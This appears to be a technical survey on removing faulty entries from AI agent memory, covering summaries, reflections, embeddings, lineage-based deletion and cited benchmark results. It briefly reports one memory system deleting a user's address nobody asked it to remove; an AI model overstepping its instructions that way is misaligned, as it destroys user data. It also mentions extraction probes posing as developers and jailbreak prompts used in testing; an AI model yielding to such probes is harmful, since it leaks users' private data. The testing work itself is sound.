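# Purging Faulty Agent Content from Summaries, Reflections and Vector Embeddings

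## How agents write summaries, reflections and embeddings from earlier notes

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks in several steps, usually with tools such as a web search or a customer database. The model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, and conversations do not change its weights, the numbers set during training. An agent that has to recognise a customer from one week to the next therefore needs a memory outside the model. In practice, this memory is a database of short texts that the program searches before the model replies. Some of these texts are *source entries*, which the agent received and stored, such as user messages, tool results or passages from a document. The others are *derived memories*, which the agent wrote or computed from entries already in the database.

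Derived memories make a faulty release hard to undo. If a company ships a bad version of its agent, the agent may store wrong entries for days before the company restores the old version, which then reads the memory the bad one left behind. By then, the agent may have included some of the wrong entries in summaries that also hold correct information, and deleting the entries does not change those summaries.

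### The memory cycle

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026), a paper on erasing agent memory, describes a loop that long-term memory systems tend to run. When new messages arrive, the program looks up stored memories on related subjects and puts them into the model's prompt, along with the new messages and a few recent ones. The model then writes new memories, which can be single facts, updates of older facts, or a summary of the session. The program indexes this new text, so the next search may return it as material for writing more memories.

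The lookup works by meaning and not by exact words. A small neural network called a text encoder turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of typically several hundred numbers, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings a and b is their cosine similarity:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| is the length of the vector a. The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A *vector index* stores the embeddings and finds the ones nearest to a query. Removing an embedding from the index is harder than it sounds. A customer's question about returning shoes will be close to a stored refund rule even if the two share almost no words. It will be about as close to a wrong refund rule as to the right one,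 because closeness depends on what a text is about, whether or not it is true.

Mem0 is an open-source memory layer that developers attach to their own agents. The developer's application sends each stretch of conversation to an "add" function and calls "search" before the next request to the model. Inside "add", the software looks up related memories, uses a model to extract new facts, removes duplicates, computes embeddings, and writes the text to an ordinary database and the embeddings to a vector database. The current version only adds facts at this step. It also keeps facts that the agent itself has stated, which earlier versions often ignored. Mem0's example is an agent telling a user that it has booked a flight for March 3rd. Keeping these statements helps the agent recall what it has done, but it also means that a wrong statement to a customer can be stored and retrieved later.

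How much of the input ends up in derived text varies. Ameur and colleagues used a model that wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns of LoCoMo, a public collection of very long conversations. They also planted 35 secrets, such as door codes, in conversations. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters copied the exact secret into a derived memory in 14 cases, and at least its topic in 22. So a detail from one message often survives in the agent's notes, but nobody can tell from the message alone whether it will.

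### Reflections and rewritten notes

A summary condenses what happened, while a *reflection* is a general conclusion that the agent draws from several earlier memories and stores as a new one. The idea comes from *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), which filled a simulated small town with characters run by GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Characters that had only raw observations generalised badly. When the researchers asked one of them, a student named Klaus, whom he would choose to spend an hour with, he picked the dormitory neighbour he met most often, although the two only saw each other in passing.

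Everything a character noticed went into a single list, the memory stream. To search it, the program gave each memory a score, the plain sum of three parts that it first rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Relevance was the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation. Importance was a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigned when the memory was created. Recency was multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory. Each retrieval therefore refreshed a memory's recency, so retrieving a faulty memory made it more likely to be retrieved again.

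The program started a reflection when the importance scores of the latest events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day. It first gave the model the 100 most recent records and asked for the three most salient high-level questions that could be answered from them. It then used each question to search the whole memory stream, numbered the retrieved records, and asked the model for five insights, each with the numbers of the records that supported it. One insight was that Klaus "is dedicated to his research on gentrification (because of 1, 2, 8, 15)". The program saved that sentence as a new memory with pointers to the four records it cited.

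Searches returned reflections alongside observations, so the model could cite an earlier reflection as evidence for a new one. Park and colleagues draw the result as a tree, with observations as the leaves and increasingly abstract thoughts above them. A wrong observation can support a conclusion two or three levels up that repeats none of its words. The pointers from each reflection to its evidence help to trace the error, but they cover only the statements the model cited. Later systems differ on whether to record those or everything in the prompt. Reflections are still in use. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of personal assistants, lists them with user personas as the upper layer of current memory designs.

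Some systems also change existing notes. In *A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), each note holds the original text of an interaction, a timestamp, keywords, tags and a short description written by the model, links to other notes, and an embedding computed from all the textual parts together. When a new note arrives, the program finds its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, and the model proposes links to them. The model may then use the new note to rewrite the neighbours' keywords, tags and descriptions, replacing the old versions. According to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the released code uses one model call for both the links and the changes to each neighbour's description and tags. This makes purging harder because a faulty note can alter the description of a sound note written a month earlier, and the original description cannot be restored unless the system keeps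 old versions.

### Four kinds of fault

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, built 150 test cases in shopping, travel and customer support around four kinds of fault. The simplest is a value corrupted by accident or by attack, such as "red" stored for a customer who likes black running shoes. The second is a stale record, which was once correct but should have been removed. In their example, a traveller switches from economy to business class, but the update fails and the old preference stays active. The third is a record stored in the wrong person's memory, such as somebody else's wish for a hotel with an airport shuttle. The fourth arises when a model distorts accurate inputs in a summary. For example, a customer reports defective headphones and asks about a refund after returning them, but the model writes in the summary that the customer wants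 to keep them and receive a replacement.

Distorted summaries and records stored under the wrong user call for somewhat different cleaning. When a summary distorts its inputs, the source entries are fine and the error begins in the derived memory. A record stored under the wrong user may be entirely true. Mem0, for instance, attaches identifiers for the user, agent or session to each memory and uses them to limit later searches, so a release that wrote the wrong identifier would make one customer's facts appear in another's searches.

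Wang and colleagues planted their faults deliberately, so their counts don't show how often each kind occurs in real use. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this in *MemDoctor*. They traced 394 wrong answers by an assistant with a memory of text and images, running on a small model, back to the step where each went wrong. The model made the error while writing a record in 18% of cases and while merging a new record into an old one in another 10%. In the rest, the assistant failed to retrieve the right evidence (34%) or to use it properly in the answer. Roughly a quarter of the failures therefore left something wrong or missing in the store itself, even though no faulty release was involved.

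### How a fault spreads

Once a faulty record is in memory, the agent tends to follow it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that when a new task closely resembles the task in a retrieved record, the agent's output often closely resembles the recorded output. They call this experience-following. It is useful when the record is good, but when the record is bad the agent repeats the mistake, and if it then stores the new result, the mistake carries over to later tasks.

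In their 2025 preprint, Xiong and colleagues ran three agents, mostly on GPT-4o-mini, under different rules for what to store. A driving agent succeeded in 40.5% of cases with a fixed memory of 180 correct examples, 32.5% when it stored every one of its own runs, and 50.9% when it stored only the runs that passed a comparison with the correct answer. An agent for querying health records followed the same pattern, with 16.9% for fixed memory, 13.0% for storing everything and 38.9% for storing only runs that passed. For an agent that detects network attacks, storing everything made almost no difference. To separate the effect of bad records from other causes, the researchers also replaced the driving agent's stored outputs with correct ones and kept the retrieved examples otherwise the same. The agent did worse with its own outputs from the start, and the gap kept growing when it stored everything.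 The models are old, and the records were whole past runs used as worked examples, which are not quite the same as a wrong fact in a summary.

Jiang and colleagues tested that situation more directly. They planted 133 wrong values in an assistant's memory, let the conversation continue with all its later merges, and then asked questions that depended on those values. In control runs, they only reordered the sentences of the same records. At the end of the conversation, 80% of the wrong values were still in memory. The assistant answered wrongly in 45% of cases, against 2% in the control runs, and in 97% of those wrong answers it quoted the faulty record as its evidence. The planted values raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other record held the right fact, and by 10 when one did. Such errors are easy to miss because an answer that quotes its source looks well founded.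 When the researchers had the model check its own answers without telling it which were wrong, it found no fault in two thirds of these cases.

Faulty content can also spread by routes other than summaries. In the cases Wang and colleagues describe, a faulty record leads the agent to make a wrong claim, then a wrong plan and tool call. The result of that call leads to a wrong answer. The agent may then write new memories about all of these steps.

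### Lineage and closure: the refund example

For example, a support agent for an online shop refunds purchases up to 30 days old. A faulty release stores the entry s1, "refunds are allowed for 90 days". Two sound entries arrive on the same day: s2, "Lee prefers e-mail", and s3, which records a refund the shop paid on day 25. On Monday the agent writes a summary r from all three. It already has a sound summary q, which it wrote from an earlier entry s0. At the end of the week it writes a reflection w from r and q. It also writes a note n, "contact Lee by e-mail", from r, and cites s2 in it.

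A record of which items the agent wrote each derived memory from is its *lineage*. The items directly behind a memory are its parents. For the shop's agent the lineage looks like this:

| Item | What it is | Parents | Source entries behind it | Depends on s1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | earlier sound entry | none | – | no |
| s1 | "refunds are allowed for 90 days" (false) | none | – | is s1 |
| s2 | "Lee prefers e-mail" | none | – | no |
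| s3 | refund paid on day 25 | none | – | no |
| q | older summary | s0 | s0 | no |
| r | Monday's summary | s1, s2, s3 | s1, s2, s3 | yes |
| w | weekly reflection | r, q | s0, s1, s2, s3 | yes, through r |
| n | "contact Lee by e-mail" | r; cites s2 | s1, s2, s3 | yes, through r |

The number of source entries behind a derived memory is its *fan-in*: 1 for q, 3 for r and n, and 4 for w.

The *closure* of a faulty item is the item together with everything derived from it, directly or through other memories. Ameur and colleagues write it as follows for a set of items Φ:

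Cl(Φ) = Φ ∪ {o : Anc(o) ∩ Φ ≠ ∅}

Anc(o) stands for the ancestors of o, meaning its parents, their parents and so on. To compute the closure of s1, start with s1 and look for items that have it as a parent. There is one, r. Two items have r as a parent, w and n, and no item has either of those as a parent, so the search stops:

Cl({s1}) = {s1, r, w, n}

The program also computed an embedding from each item's text, so a fault that reaches the text also reaches the embedding. Here the fault reaches four texts and their four embeddings, but not the other four items (s0, s2, s3 and q).

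Every item in the closure could have been influenced by s1, but may still be correct. The note n is in the closure, for example, but its information about Lee is true, and s2 confirms it. The closure can also miss items that contain the error. Suppose the agent promises a customer 90 days and the customer writes back, "you told me I had 90 days". That message is a source entry without parents, so following the lineage from s1 will never lead to it, although it contains the same false limit. Ameur and colleagues make the same point about secrets, noting that if a user repeats a door code in a second message, forgetting the first message does not remove the code.

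If the shop deletes only s1, the index still contains r, w and n, and the agent keeps finding them. Nguyen and colleagues describe this gap in personal assistants generally, where a claim in a user's profile may stay active after the conversation that supported it is gone. s3 doesn't expose the error either, because a refund on day 25 is allowed under either a 30-day or a 90-day limit.

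## The case for deleting the faulty entry and letting corrections replace it

The simplest purge deletes the faulty entry, stores a correct one and leaves the rest of the memory alone. In the refund example, the shop would delete s1 and add a new entry, "refunds are allowed for 30 days". This takes one delete and one write, however large the memory is. It needs no lineage, so it also works on older memories that have no lineage records. It also keeps all the correct information, including the note about Lee's e-mail preference and the correct parts of Monday's summary.

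Withdrawing everything the entry may have influenced can remove far more content than deleting the entry alone. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, points out that many assistants always include the last exchange in the next prompt. Each reply then depends on the one before it, so a strict rule would remove the whole conversation after the faulty message.

Supporters of simple deletion can also argue that the derived memories will mostly need no separate cleanup. Summaries are shorter than their inputs, so they omit many details, including most of the exact secrets that Ameur and colleagues planted. If a wrong value does get through, a newer entry can outweigh it. The errors that Jiang and colleagues planted did much less harm when another record held the right fact.

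### What "delete" reaches in current products

ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so deleting a chat does not delete a memory saved from it, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Deleting the memory leaves the chat and any mentions in other conversations in place. To remove a detail completely, a user has to look for it in the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, stored files and connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" option only reduces how often ChatGPT brings up the detail. Deleted chats disappear from view at once, and OpenAI erases them from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for legal reasons and de-identified data.

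Zep, a memory service for agents, removes more. Zep's *How Graph Creation Works* explains that the service stores each message or document chunk as an "episode". A language model then extracts entities and facts from the episode and writes them into a graph, linked to the episodes they came from. When a developer deletes an episode, Zep also deletes the entities and facts that came from that episode alone. It keeps those that other episodes share but, according to Zep's *Deleting Data from the Graph*, does not rewrite their names or summaries, which may still contain information from the deleted episode. If the episode had caused Zep to mark an older fact as invalid, that fact also stays invalid. A shop could therefore delete the 90-day rule and find that the correct 30-day rule is still marked invalid.

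AgentCore Memory, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), stores raw "events" separately from long-term records. AWS describes a background process that extracts information from new events and merges it with existing records. The call documented in AWS's *DeleteEvent* permanently removes one event, but removing a long-term record requires a separate call, documented in AWS's *delete_memory_record*. AWS's tool description, reproduced by the third-party catalogue PolicyLayer in *memory_delete_event*, warns that deleting an event does not affect records already extracted from it. Since September 2026, developers can also send content straight to the extraction step without storing an event, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports direct ingestion to long-term memory* (2026). If faulty content arrives this way, the service has no source entry to delete.

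Some products also keep old copies. In the memory stores that Anthropic provides for agents, developers can still list a deleted memory's earlier versions until a retention period ends. Keeping these versions raises a privacy concern, but it could help a company see what a memory contained before a bad release changed it.

These calls all work as documented, but in ChatGPT and AgentCore, and partly in Zep, someone still has to find the derived records and deal with them separately.

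### How much survives in summaries

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures what summaries keep. The researchers planted three random codes, such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, in each of 500 chat histories from a public benchmark. The agent stored either the user's raw messages, a list of key facts, or a one-sentence summary of each session. The researchers then tried to extract the codes by asking for them directly, asking what the agent remembered about the user, and posing as developers who wanted a dump of its memory.

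When memory held raw messages, extraction recovered 73% of the codes from an agent running on Gemma 3 12B and 70% from one on GPT-4o-mini. When memory held key facts instead, the figures fell to 29% and 28%, while the agents' ability to answer ordinary questions about the user fell by only four or five percentage points. One-sentence summaries cut extraction to 2% for GPT-4o-mini but left it at 27% for Gemma.

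This is good evidence that summarising drops detail, but a random code is especially easy for a summary to lose. Chen and colleagues also scored how well the agents remembered ordinary facts about the user. When Gemma's memory went from raw messages to one-sentence summaries, its recall fell from about 40% to 32% for facts that depend on an exact string, but only from 44% to 43% for facts that can be reworded. A summary would probably keep "Refunds are allowed for 90 days" because it is short, easy to reword and useful for answering customers.

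The deletion test compared five modes using 50 histories. The last column gives the share of codes the researchers could still extract from Gemma's memory when it held key-fact summaries.

| Mode | Raw messages | Summaries | Codes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | unchanged | unchanged | 21% |
| Raw only | code removed, old embeddings kept | unchanged | 21% |
| Raw plus re-summarising | code removed, new embeddings | written again from the cleaned messages | 0% |
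| Full purge | code removed, new embeddings | code removed, new embeddings | 0% |
| Tombstone | code replaced by a redaction mark, new embeddings | same | 0% |

GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same result, with 22% left after raw-only deletion and none after the last three modes. In the current version of the paper, re-summarising removes the residue completely, contrary to an earlier abstract.

The 21% figure is the same with no deletion at all, so it isn't evidence that deletion mostly worked. Summarising had already lost most of the codes, and deleting the raw text removed none of those that the summaries still held. The figure is also rough because it comes from only 50 histories (the confidence interval runs from 15% to 26%). The zeros deserve some caution too, because a code counted only if the agent reproduced it exactly. That works for random strings, but it would miss a false rule that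 the agent had reworded.

### Asking the agent to forget

Users mostly delete information by asking the assistant to forget it. In August 2026, Ohrimenko told ChatGPT a fact and asked it to forget what she had said, but the fact came back in the next exchange. With Microsoft 365 Copilot, she also removed the fact from the list of saved memories, and Copilot replied that it would not retain the information. Copilot still referred to the fact later because the chat history contained it.

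Google's Gemini lets users delete single messages, so Ohrimenko tried a more careful deletion there. The user in her example says "I live in Paris" and then asks about a nearby river, swimming and museums. She deleted every message that named Paris, so a keyword search for the city would have found nothing more to remove. An answer about swimming in the Seine and a list of museums starting with the Louvre remained. When the user then asked for a job application paragraph that named a preferred city, Gemini's paragraph named Paris.

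These are single demonstrations, but Ohrimenko also ran larger tests with small OpenAI models. She gave each model ten facts about an invented person, asked it to forget one, and repeated this for 100 people. The models had answered every question about these facts correctly before the request. Afterwards, gpt-4.1-nano still answered 96% correctly and gpt-5-nano 98.5%. On a second set of facts, about made-up authors, gpt-5-nano's accuracy rose from 89% to 95%, perhaps because the request repeated the fact shortly before the question. The whole conversation stayed in the prompt in these runs, so they show whether a model obeys a request to forget but don't test real deletion.

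An operator could instead search for all entries that resemble the fault and delete them. Ohrimenko tried this on 20 of the invented people. When she deleted only messages with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the unwanted fact, the model could still answer about 80% of the questions about it. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 cut this to 9%, but accuracy on the facts that should have stayed fell from 100% to 86%. At 0.1, that accuracy fell to 25.8%. The right threshold also varied between datasets, so an operator can't simply copy one from elsewhere. Deleting by similarity loses the main advantage of simple deletion, which is that it removes no sound memory. Ohrimenko's own system, DeLLM, follows lineage instead of similarity.

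Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested forget requests made in conversation on a larger scale in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* Their benchmark, BEMULA, has 50 synthetic dialogues with 135 forget requests and 1,742 questions. Each dialogue has a second version in which small talk replaces the requests, so a system that never stored a fact gets no credit for forgetting it. To pass, the agent must report the information as gone, withstand five kinds of probing question, still know unrelated facts and be able to learn similar new ones. They ran six memory systems, and a setup with the full conversation in the prompt, on up to three language models. The best combination passed two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none.

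In most of these systems, a request to remove a fact left the stored facts unchanged. The simplest system saved the request like any other message. SimpleMem never edits a note after writing it, and LightMem updates its memory offline, too late to act on the request. LangMem can delete notes during a conversation if a developer enables the option, but with GPT-5.6-Luna it also deleted facts that nobody had asked it to remove, such as a street address.

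Corrections worked much better than plain deletion. Some requests gave a new value to replace the old one, such as a preference for Italian restaurants instead of Thai ones. With the two stronger language models, every system gave the new value in at least 61.9% of these cases. But the old value often remained in memory, and no system scored above 30.5% for withholding it when probed. For the systems that forgot least, indirect questions and yes-or-no guesses usually revealed more than jailbreak prompts did. A customer who asked an indirect question could therefore get an old refund rule without meaning to.

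The pass mark is harsh, and Xie and colleagues deliberately never called a delete function themselves. A company that can edit its own database is in a better position than the users in this benchmark. BEMULA still shows that a company can't rely on a correction in conversation to make the agent clean its memory.

### When a correction and the old record meet

When a new fact contradicts an old one, many memory systems keep the old fact and mark it as invalid, which lets a company look up later what the agent believed at a given time. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether this mark has any effect when the agent reads its memory. They used Graphiti, Zep (which runs on the same engine), Mem0, LangMem and cognee. Each of nine scenarios had a revoked rule and its replacement. In one, the old rule allowed exporting personal data to outside vendors,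 and the new rule forbade it. Each of nine models ran every scenario ten times.

In the first set of runs, the researchers wrote both rules into memory and marked the old one as revoked. Graphiti returned the revoked rule by default, while Mem0 returned it only when the researchers switched on an option to include expired records. In both systems, the revoked rule came first in the search results for all 81 combinations of scenario and model. Shen and colleagues suggest that the old rules ranked higher because their wording was more absolute. The prompt contained only the text of the two rules, with no indication of which one was still in force. The agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%).

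Filtering out revoked records before the agent read them reduced the rate of unsafe actions to zero. Telling the model to disregard superseded facts only reduced it to 37.2%.

However, the filter works only if someone has marked the old record, and a company that simply stores a correction relies on the software to do this. Shen and colleagues tested whether the software does so by giving the systems ordinary text in which the new rule contradicted the old one. Zep marked the old rule as revoked in six of the nine scenarios and Graphiti in four. Mem0, LangMem and cognee never marked it and kept both rules. Zep also doesn't pass the mark to the application, so a developer can't filter by it.

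Shen and colleagues built a guard that compares the retrieved facts and withholds the older of two that conflict. When corrections were written in ordinary text, it cut unsafe actions to zero on Mem0, but only from 364 to 315 out of 810 on Zep. An early version inferred which fact was older from the order of the search results. On a system that supplied no dates, that version withheld the current rule and raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%, so a correction needs a date that the application can read.

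It may help more to put the right rule into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model gets with every request. In scenarios where the system prompt forbade the unsafe action, agents took it in 12.9% of trials, compared with 81.0% in the other scenarios. The two sets of scenarios covered different situations, though, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap.

Even a perfect filter can fail once the agent writes to its own memory. In another experiment on Graphiti, agents that had followed the revoked rule recorded their decision, and new agents then worked on related tasks with the filter on. When the researchers saved the decision as an explicit record, the new agents took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs on the first task and 83.1% on the third. When the decision went through Graphiti's normal intake, which discarded most of these notes, the rate was 7.5% to 12.8%.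 Mem0 now keeps the agent's own statements as facts, so an agent built on it may be closer to the explicit-record case.

### What the shop would see

Suppose the shop deletes s1 along with its embedding and stores a correction, c, with the 30-day limit. On day 60, a customer asks whether she can still return a pair of shoes. The search returns c, but also the summary r and the reflection w, which cover refund periods too and still contain the 90-day limit. If the prompt includes only their text, the agent sees one memory with the 30-day limit and two with the 90-day limit.

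It may still give the right answer, and the results for replacement requests in BEMULA suggest that it often will. But the next weekly reflection could combine r, w and c and turn the two limits into a new rule, for example that loyal customers get 90 days, which would be newer than the correction. The shop could delete r and w by hand, but r also holds Lee's preference and the record of the refund on day 25. And if the shop deletes the lineage record of s1 along with the entry, it loses the starting point for finding everything that s1 influenced.

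### When deleting the entry is enough

Simple deletion works when nothing else depends on the entry. In Chen and colleagues' test, when Gemma's memory held only raw messages and no summaries, removing the code from those messages cut the share of recoverable codes from 79% to zero. Deletion also works for a derived memory that no other text draws on. If the error had started in w, the shop would only need to delete w, as long as the agent had not yet used it in an answer.

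Deleting a faulty entry early can keep its content out of summaries and long-term records. AgentCore extracts its long-term records in the background, so an event deleted before extraction starts should leave nothing behind. If a company's agent writes its summaries at night, the company has until the evening to delete an entry from that morning. In Zep, deleting an episode also deletes its facts if no other episode supports them and their content has not reached a shared summary.

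Deleting the entry and adding a correction may also be enough when the error would do little harm if it came back. If an agent occasionally recommends red running shoes to a customer who prefers black, few people would pay for a larger repair. A larger repair is easier to justify for a wrong refund limit, which costs money each time the agent applies it.

A company can delete s1 without any lineage, but it can't know that s1 left no traces without a log of what the agent wrote after s1 arrived and whether s1 was in the prompt at the time. Without that log, deletion is only safe if the agent has written nothing since s1 arrived.

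## The case for withdrawing everything derived from the fault

A company that has logged the contents of each prompt can trace s1 to the summary r, and r to the reflection w and the note n, then make all four unavailable to the agent. This is *cascading invalidation*, the withdrawal of a fault's whole closure. The argument for it is that a language model can use anything in its prompt, and nobody can reliably tell from the output what it used. Any output is therefore suspect, even if it looks correct, when the prompt contained the fault or something derived from it.

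### Why reading the memories is not enough

Reading the derived memories and withdrawing only those that mention 90 days could miss others affected by the fault. An agent that had read r might write that the shop's returns policy is more generous than its competitors'. That sentence contains no number, and a reader who knows the real limit can't tell where it came from. A summary can also be wrong by omission, for example if the agent left out a correct rule because it contradicted s1.

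Computer security handles this kind of problem with information-flow control. Software attaches a label such as "untrusted" to data and passes the label on to everything computed from it. In an ordinary program, the software can follow individual variables, so a result computed without the untrusted data doesn't get the label, but language models don't allow this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, points out that these models mix all their inputs, and it lists separating them again as an open research problem. Until someone solves it, the safe rule is that a model's output inherits the labels of everything in the prompt. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) adopts this rule for agents and describes it as sound but possibly too conservative.

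### How a fault spreads through a conversation

Ohrimenko turns this rule into a definition of deletion. Let context(m) be the set of messages in the prompt when the model wrote message m, and let context⁻¹(m) be the set of replies that the model wrote with m in the prompt. The messages that depend on m are then:

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every m′ in context⁻¹(m)

The definition is recursive, so it also covers replies that m contributed to only through another reply. A deletion is correct if it removes all of Dep(m) and keeps everything else. Without the second condition, deleting the whole history would count as correct.

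For example, a user says in message 1 that she lives in Paris. The model has message 1 in its prompt when it writes replies 2, 4 and 8, but not when it writes reply 6. No other reply draws on those three, so Dep(1) = {1, 2, 4, 8}. Messages 3, 5, 6 and 7 can stay.

An old message can still affect an assistant's replies after it has left the context window. Ohrimenko tested this by showing gpt-4.1-nano only the last five messages at each step. When the model wrote message 8, message 1 was no longer in the window. Message 4 was, and the model had written it with message 1 in the window. Message 8 still revealed the user's location. If each window contains the previous reply, Dep(1) therefore runs to the end of the conversation, whatever the size of the window. A running summary has the same effect, because the model writes it from all earlier messages and reads it before every later reply, so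 everything that follows a fault depends on that fault.

DeLLM, Ohrimenko's system, avoids both. For every question, it starts a fresh model session, searches the stored messages, and adds to the prompt at most five whose cosine similarity to the question is above 0.25. It then saves the reply with links to the messages in the prompt. To delete a message, it follows the links forward and removes everything it reaches.

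The table shows how often the models could answer questions about deleted facts concerning the invented people and authors in Ohrimenko's forget-request tests. The last column gives the score of a model without memory, which can only guess.

| Facts | Model | Before deletion | After deletion | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | gpt-4.1-nano | 100% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Invented people | gpt-5-nano | 100% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
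| Made-up authors | gpt-4.1-nano | 95% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Made-up authors | gpt-5-nano | 92.5% | 37.5% | 35% |

After deletion, DeLLM scored at most 2.5 percentage points above the model without memory. Ohrimenko checked the store by hand and found nothing left that contained the answers, so the remaining correct answers were guesses. Accuracy on the facts meant to be kept didn't fall in any of the four cases. For facts about authors, it rose from 83.5% to 89.3% with gpt-4.1-nano and from 76.3% to 85.3% with gpt-5-nano, possibly because the deleted facts no longer took up any of the five places in the prompt.

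Showing the model only five messages can reduce accuracy, though. On 100 conversations between people, each five sessions long, DeLLM answered 79% of questions correctly with gpt-4.1-nano, compared with 84% when the model received the whole conversation. With gpt-5-nano, the figures were 69% and 76%. On the longer list of facts about authors, DeLLM was more accurate than using the full history with both models.

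These tests favor DeLLM because each fact stood in its own message, the request named exactly what to delete, and none of the runs included summaries. The conversations between people couldn't be used to test deletion by lineage, because they hadn't passed through DeLLM and had no links to follow. Companies have the same problem with memories that predate their lineage records. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), a system that condenses its notes without recording lineage has already destroyed the path that a later deletion would need to follow.

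### Two rules for recording lineage

Ameur and colleagues tested the approach on summaries and extracted facts. Their system, Linera, encrypts an agent's memory so that forgetting one entry also makes its derived memories unreadable. They compared two rules for deciding which items count as a memory's parents.

The *sound rule* records everything in the model's prompt when it wrote the memory: the new messages, any earlier messages the software included with them, and every memory the search returned. The rule requires no knowledge of how the model works, because the software only has to observe the prompt. Adding it to Mem0, together with Linera's encrypted storage, took about 140 lines of code.

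The *attributed rule* records only the three items in the prompt whose embeddings are closest to the new memory. This keeps the lineage short, but an embedding reflects what a text is mainly about. If a long summary is mostly about late deliveries, with one line on refunds, s1 may not be among its three closest items, and purging s1 would then leave the summary in place.

In the main experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model summarised each session after reading its messages and the three most similar earlier memories. Under the sound rule, each derived memory had 24.8 parents on average, so the attributed rule left out roughly seven in eight of them.

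### Why nothing outside the closure can depend on the fault

Under the sound rule, everything outside the closure of a source entry s is provably independent of what s contained. The proof assumes that the source entries are independent of one another and that a language model's output depends only on its prompt, its weights and some randomness.

To see why, go through the items in the order in which the system stored them, and look at those outside the closure:

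- If the item is a source entry, it is a different one from s, and is independent of s by assumption.
- If the item is a derived memory, none of its parents is in the closure, or it would be in the closure too. The parents are older, so the argument has already shown that they don't depend on s. The prompt contained only these parents, so the prompt doesn't depend on s either, and neither does the text that the model wrote from it.

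In the refund example, the older summary q was derived only from s0, so s1 can't have influenced it. The shop can keep q without reading it.

Ameur and colleagues name three limits that no storage system can remove. The model's weights may already contain the information, other source entries may repeat it, and someone may have copied it out of the system before the purge. Repetition is the most serious of these for a faulty release, and it can occur even if no customer quotes the 90-day promise back to the agent. If the agent pays a refund on day 60 because of s1, it stores the payment system's confirmation as a new source entry. The confirmation is accurate, but a later summary could include a 90-day limit inferred from it.

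The proof also takes the items in each prompt as given, but a fault can change which items are included without appearing in the prompt. If s1 had caused Zep to mark the correct 30-day rule as invalid, later summaries could lack the rule even though s1 was never in their prompts. Those summaries would be wrong but outside the closure, so a purge also has to undo such status changes.

### Keys that make a whole closure unreadable

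Linera encrypts each memory with its own key, and a derived memory's key depends on the keys of its parents. Every item gets a random tag t. A function F turns the tag into a secret number, using a secret state S that the system keeps. For a source entry, this number is the key. For a derived memory, the system combines it with the parents' keys in a one-way function H. The keys in the refund example are:

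key(s1) = F(S, t_s1)

key(r) = H(key(s1), key(s2), key(s3), F(S, t_r))

key(w) = H(key(r), key(q), F(S, t_w))

key(n) = H(key(r), key(s2), F(S, t_n))

To forget s1, the system changes S so that it can no longer compute F for that one tag, which cryptographers call a puncture. F works like a tree whose root is a secret number. Hashing a number produces two new ones, a left and a right branch, and the tag's 32 bits determine which branch to take at each level. The number at the end is F(S, t). To puncture a tag, the system deletes the root and every number on the path to that tag, and keeps the numbers that branch off the path, at most 32 of them. It can still use these to compute F for every other tag, but nobody can use them to recover the deleted result, because hashing is one-way.

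Computing key(r) requires key(s1), and computing key(w) or key(n) requires key(r). One puncture therefore makes the whole closure unreadable, including copies in old backups, and the system doesn't have to find the three derived memories first. The keys of s0, s2, s3 and q don't involve s1, so those memories stay readable. If the error had started in w, the system could puncture the tag of w without affecting r.

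Linera also encrypts the embeddings, because an attacker can recover much of a text from its embedding. It encrypts them in groups, and each group's key depends on all the group's members. In a test with a million items and no chains of derived memories, forgetting one source entry took 9 milliseconds.

Most fault purges do not need encryption. Ameur and colleagues built Linera for privacy requests, where the data must become permanently unreadable. A shop that repairs a refund rule mainly wants the agent to stop using the bad memories, and Ohrimenko notes that marking them as unavailable is enough for that. The shop can then still examine them and restore any that turn out to be sound, which would be impossible with Linera, though both approaches need the same lineage.

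### What survived under each scheme

The leakage test used the planted secrets, such as door codes, from the same conversations. Ameur and colleagues asked each scheme to forget the messages containing the secrets, then acted as an attacker with every file and all current keys. They searched readable records and the raw bytes of the files for the exact secrets, tried to identify the secrets from embeddings, and checked whether readable derived memories still mentioned each secret's topic. The small model wrote the memory for 35 secrets, and a 7-billion-parameter model wrote it for 71 in a second campaign.

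| Scheme | Recovered, small model (of 35) | Recovered, larger model (of 71) | Items erased, small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 | 70 | 35 |
| One key per item, independent of other items | 22 | 67 | 35 |
| One key per five sessions | 22 | 67 | 35 |
| Linera, attributed rule | 3 | 13 | 56 |
| Linera, sound rule | 0 | 0 | 526 |

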